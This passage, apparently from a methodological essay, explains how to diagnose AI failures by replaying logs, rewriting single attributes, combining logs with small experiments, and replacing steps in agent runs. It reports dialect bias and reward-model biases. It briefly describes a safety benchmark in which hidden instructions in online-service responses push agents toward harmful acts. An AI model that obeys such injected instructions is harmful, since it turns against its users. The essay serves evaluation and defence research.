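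A replay must also reproduce the conditions under which the failures happened. In the version of the example where the chatbot cut off long conversations, short, isolated requests would never reach the length limit, so the languages would look equal. The investigator has to replay whole conversations through the product's own software, once with the limit in force and once without it:

| | English | Swahili |
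|---|---|---|
| Limit in force | 0.95% | 3.2% |
| Limit lifted | 0.5% | 0.5% |

These results would show that language affects failures, and that it does so only through the limit.

### Rewriting one attribute

Translating a request changes its token count, wording and sometimes tone at once, so investigators who want to know which part of a trait matters have to make smaller changes. *Aligning to What?* (2025) recounts that sociolinguists have done this with speech since 1960, when Lambert and colleagues introduced the *matched-guise test*. Listeners hear the same passage in two accents and answer questions about the speakers.

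*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the test to language models. The researchers showed each model a text in African American English or standard American English and asked about the person behind it, without mentioning race. In one experiment, the models had to decide a criminal trial in which the text was the only evidence. They chose to convict 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The newest of the 12 model versions tested was an early GPT-4.

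Some of the texts were 2,019 tweets in African American English, each matched with a standard English version that had the same meaning. These pairs isolate the effect of the dialect's wording. Other texts were unrelated tweets by different people, which could also differ in topic. They are closer to what a tool for screening job applicants would read, because applicants who speak different dialects may also write about different things. Hofmann and colleagues found broadly consistent results with both kinds of text. They also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not explain the results.

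In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate the same matched tweets for traits such as intelligence and aggression. The bias persisted and was larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together. A replay that shows a model one text at a time could therefore understate the bias of a product that ranks applicants against one another.

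The crowd workers who wrote the standard versions of these tweets may have changed more than the dialect. Automatic editing has the same problem. Lengthening a man's hair in an artificial face often added a beard, and Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o tends to correct spelling mistakes even when told to change only some other feature.

They demonstrated the resulting bias on a reward model, the kind of model that scores answers during training. They added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant. One review scored as follows:

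| Version | Begins with a vowel | Spelling mistakes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that an initial vowel costs 2 points. The solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites:

effect of the attribute = reward of the second rewrite − reward of the first rewrite

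Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the difference is 0, as expected. As Reber and colleagues added more mistakes to the reviews that began with a vowel, the comparison with the originals became more misleading, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. When they applied double rewriting to leading reward models, much of the models' apparent preference for long answers disappeared. The same method could also show whether OpenAI's reward favoured the word "goblin" itself.

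Double rewriting requires that the unintended changes be the same in both directions and that their effect on the score not depend on the attribute under study. Translation may not meet the first requirement. If a translator writes fluent English but stiff Swahili, translating a request into Swahili and back will not cancel the stiffness, because only the Swahili version has it. To check for this, the investigator can take requests that users originally wrote in Swahili, translate them into English and back, and see whether they fail more often than the originals.

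### A small experiment combined with replay

A replay produces new answers but does not show how they would have affected users. Logs contain some outcomes, such as ratings or later complaints, but users often choose which model to use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise writing, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries more highly. The reader's taste is then an unrecorded confounder.

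They combine three sources of data: a large log in which users chose their model, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that replays stored requests with any of the models. Their theorem states that the experiment and the simulator together are enough to determine how good each model is. The simulator shows how often a model gives each possible answer, and the experiment shows how good each answer is on average:

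value of a model for a request = Σ P(answer | request, model) × average outcome of that answer in the experiment

In a hypothetical example, two models answer a question about a medicine, and each answer either includes the drug warning or leaves it out:

| | Warning included | Warning left out |
|---|---|---|
| Users harmed, in the experiment | 1% | 6% |
| Share of model A's answers, in the replay | 90% | 10% |
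| Share of model B's answers, in the replay | 60% | 40% |

Model A: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

Model B: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%

Now suppose that half of the users check medical advice with a pharmacist, and that these careful users all choose model B while everyone else chooses model A. Of the careful users, 0.2% come to harm after an answer with the warning and 2% after one without it. For everyone else, the rates are 1.8% and 10%. The log would then record harm to 0.9% of model B's users and 2.6% of model A's, so model B would look safer even though it is the more dangerous model.

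The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, and comparing the randomly assigned groups would also give an unbiased answer for those models. The simulator mainly adds precision, because in the example every user who received a warning helps to estimate the outcome of a warning, whichever model wrote it. The simulator has to reproduce the models' behaviour faithfully, and it can't estimate the outcome of a kind of answer that nobody received in the experiment. The experiment must also measure the outcome in the same way as the intended use, and its requests must be representative.

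Under these conditions, the log can be confounded, because it is used only to make the estimates more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this with news summaries, so the results concern quality. They measured *regret*, how far the recommended model's score falls short of the best model's. With 2,000 log entries and only 20 experimental results, the best method that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental results, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

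A method that used the log's outcomes and ignored the experiment's also reached 0.0128, so the confounding in this test seems to have had little effect. A log from a real product could be much more misleading. Jin and Syrgkanis created both the log and the experiment by resampling stored summaries.

The theorem does not extend to multi-turn conversations. It requires that the user's hidden state affect the model's answer only through the stored request and the choice of model. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on her state of mind and on the previous answer. A frightened user who gets a brusque reply may stop writing, whereas a kinder reply from another model might have led her to mention that she is pregnant. Replaying her logged messages with the second model would create a conversation that would never have happened. The investigator can still give both models the same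 conversation so far and compare their next answers. To compare whole conversations, the company has to assign users to models at random and let the conversations take place.

### Comparing runs of the same task

Some benchmarks have each model attempt a task several times, so the runs can be compared without editing them. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used a benchmark in which 22 models tried 108 tasks three times each, using tools such as calendars and databases. In 515 of the 2,286 combinations of model and task, the same model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Neither the model's general ability nor the task's difficulty can explain a difference between those runs, because both stay the same. The benchmark measures only task success, so these results don't directly show what causes safety failures.

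For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Successful runs matched this list more closely than failed runs of the same model did. The average difference was 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1, across the 488 combinations with enough data. Lee concludes that drifting from the usual tools causes agents to fail.

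The comparison does not establish that. Chance varied between the runs, but nobody assigned an agent to use particular tools. If an agent misreads a file early on, it may later try unusual tools and also fail at the task:

unusual tools ← misread file → failure

Making the agent use the standard tools would not correct its misreading. The failure could also come first. An agent that is already stuck may try something unusual, and one that gives up early never uses the tools that the last steps require.

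Lee found no significant difference in tool use during the first half of the runs, and takes this as evidence of gradual drift rather than a single mistake. But the measure records only which tools an agent used, so it would miss an early mistake in how the agent used a tool or understood the result. If the agents got into trouble first and changed tools afterwards, we would expect the difference in tool use to appear late.

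The paper also uses the correlation to estimate that if the third of runs that match the list least were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Across the 515 mixed combinations, the average run succeeded 49% of the time. If restarted runs did equally well, restarting would provide about half of the projected gain even if the choice of tools had no effect.

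Lee acknowledges that something unrecorded may influence both tool use and success, and proposes an experiment to test this. The investigator would copy a run at the three-quarter point, let one copy continue, and steer the other back to the standard tools. The investigator would thus assign the behaviour, which did not happen in the original comparison.

### Replacing one step of an agent's run

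Many studies of agents have a person or a judge model read a finished run and name the cause of the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such labels can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. They examined a safety benchmark in which hidden instructions direct an agent to do something harmful. Among the tasks they could classify, 84.6% delivered the attack through responses from online services, and these responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. Because the two shares are nearly equal, the second doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks delivered this way.

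The alternative is to change a step and see what happens. *CausalFlow*, a method by Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in a paper of the same name, takes a failed run and has a language model propose three small corrections to a step. It then works out the rest of the run again and counts the step as responsible if any of the three corrections leads to success. Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%):

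| Type of task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% |
| Programming | 488 | 41.2% |
| Difficult web searches | 146 | 21.9% |
| Medical web searches | 335 | 44.5% |

These figures measure correctness, not safety, and they probably overstate how well the method finds causes. The model that proposed the corrections could see the right answer, although it had instructions not to use it. In a test without the answer, the proposals' success rate fell by 21 percentage points for the difficult web searches and by 6 for the medical ones. Only the programming tasks were checked by running the code. For the rest, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. A human check of the two kinds of web search lowered their repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%.

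The method itself also caused some of the failures. The agent had to record its work in a structured format so that its steps could be replaced, and this reduced its accuracy in mathematics from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

The scoring rule also gives credit for lucky reruns. Suppose a rerun from any step has a 10% chance of success, whatever the correction. At least one of three reruns from a step would succeed 27% of the time. With three reruns from each of ten steps, the method would find at least one "responsible" step in 96% of runs.

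Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add the missing control. Their benchmark restores a simulated office system to its state just before the chosen step, substitutes a new action and lets the same agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's original action five times as a placebo:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Of 13 models that chose which step to change and what new action to take there, the best achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures. Canale and Soulis had kept only failures that recurred reliably, and the placebo succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. The result therefore applies to systematic failures, not intermittent ones.

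Fixing a run by changing one step does not prove that the failure began there. If an agent misreads the refund policy at step 3 and pays out too much at step 20, correcting either step may prevent the loss. Shah (2026) observes in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. Changing step 3 tests whether the misreading led to the overpayment, while changing step 20 tests whether a last-minute check would have been enough to prevent it. Both tests can be useful, but they lead to different repairs.

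All of this requires an accurate copy of the agent's situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. Once the copies included this position, all 24 matched. Investigators should therefore compare a replay with the original run, not just with another replay. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise separates deciding which reconstructed situations are fit for analysis from searching for a cause. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests, the differences never changed the final result,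 so it is unclear how often they would lead to a wrong explanation.

### What replays leave out and which design to use first

Replays cannot show how users would have reacted to a different answer, nor can they bring back a web page that has changed or a retired model. If a newer model handles the same request safely, that does not explain why the old one failed. Privacy rules may require a company to delete conversations or remove names from them, and if the model reacted to a name, the edited text will no longer trigger the failure. Teams can write similar requests instead, but may leave out the detail that triggered the failure.

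If a group of requests failed far more often in the log than in repeated replays with the same model, the cause may be something the replay did not copy, such as the server or the load on it. Anthropic's token-selection bug, for example, depended on how many requests the hardware processed together, so it could easily have disappeared in replay.

Investigators should first read the exact input that reached the model, since this takes almost no effort. They should then rerun the unchanged requests several times to measure how often the model fails. If the failures recur, they can use a crossed replay to test the suspected trait against its main alternative. They should rewrite single attributes only after the trait passes that test, because each rewrite needs its own controls. For agents, comparing successful and failed runs of the same task can suggest which step to change, and investigators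 can then test that change in a replay with a placebo.

An experiment on real users is the only one of these designs that includes their reactions, but it should usually come last because it takes time and may expose people to failures. A developer who has a repair ready can release it to a random half of users first. If cut-off conversations are the cause in the Swahili example, keeping every input whole should lower the failure rate from 3.2% to 0.5% in that half and leave it unchanged in the other. About 390 Swahili conversations in each half, all from different users, would be enough to detect a drop of that size.
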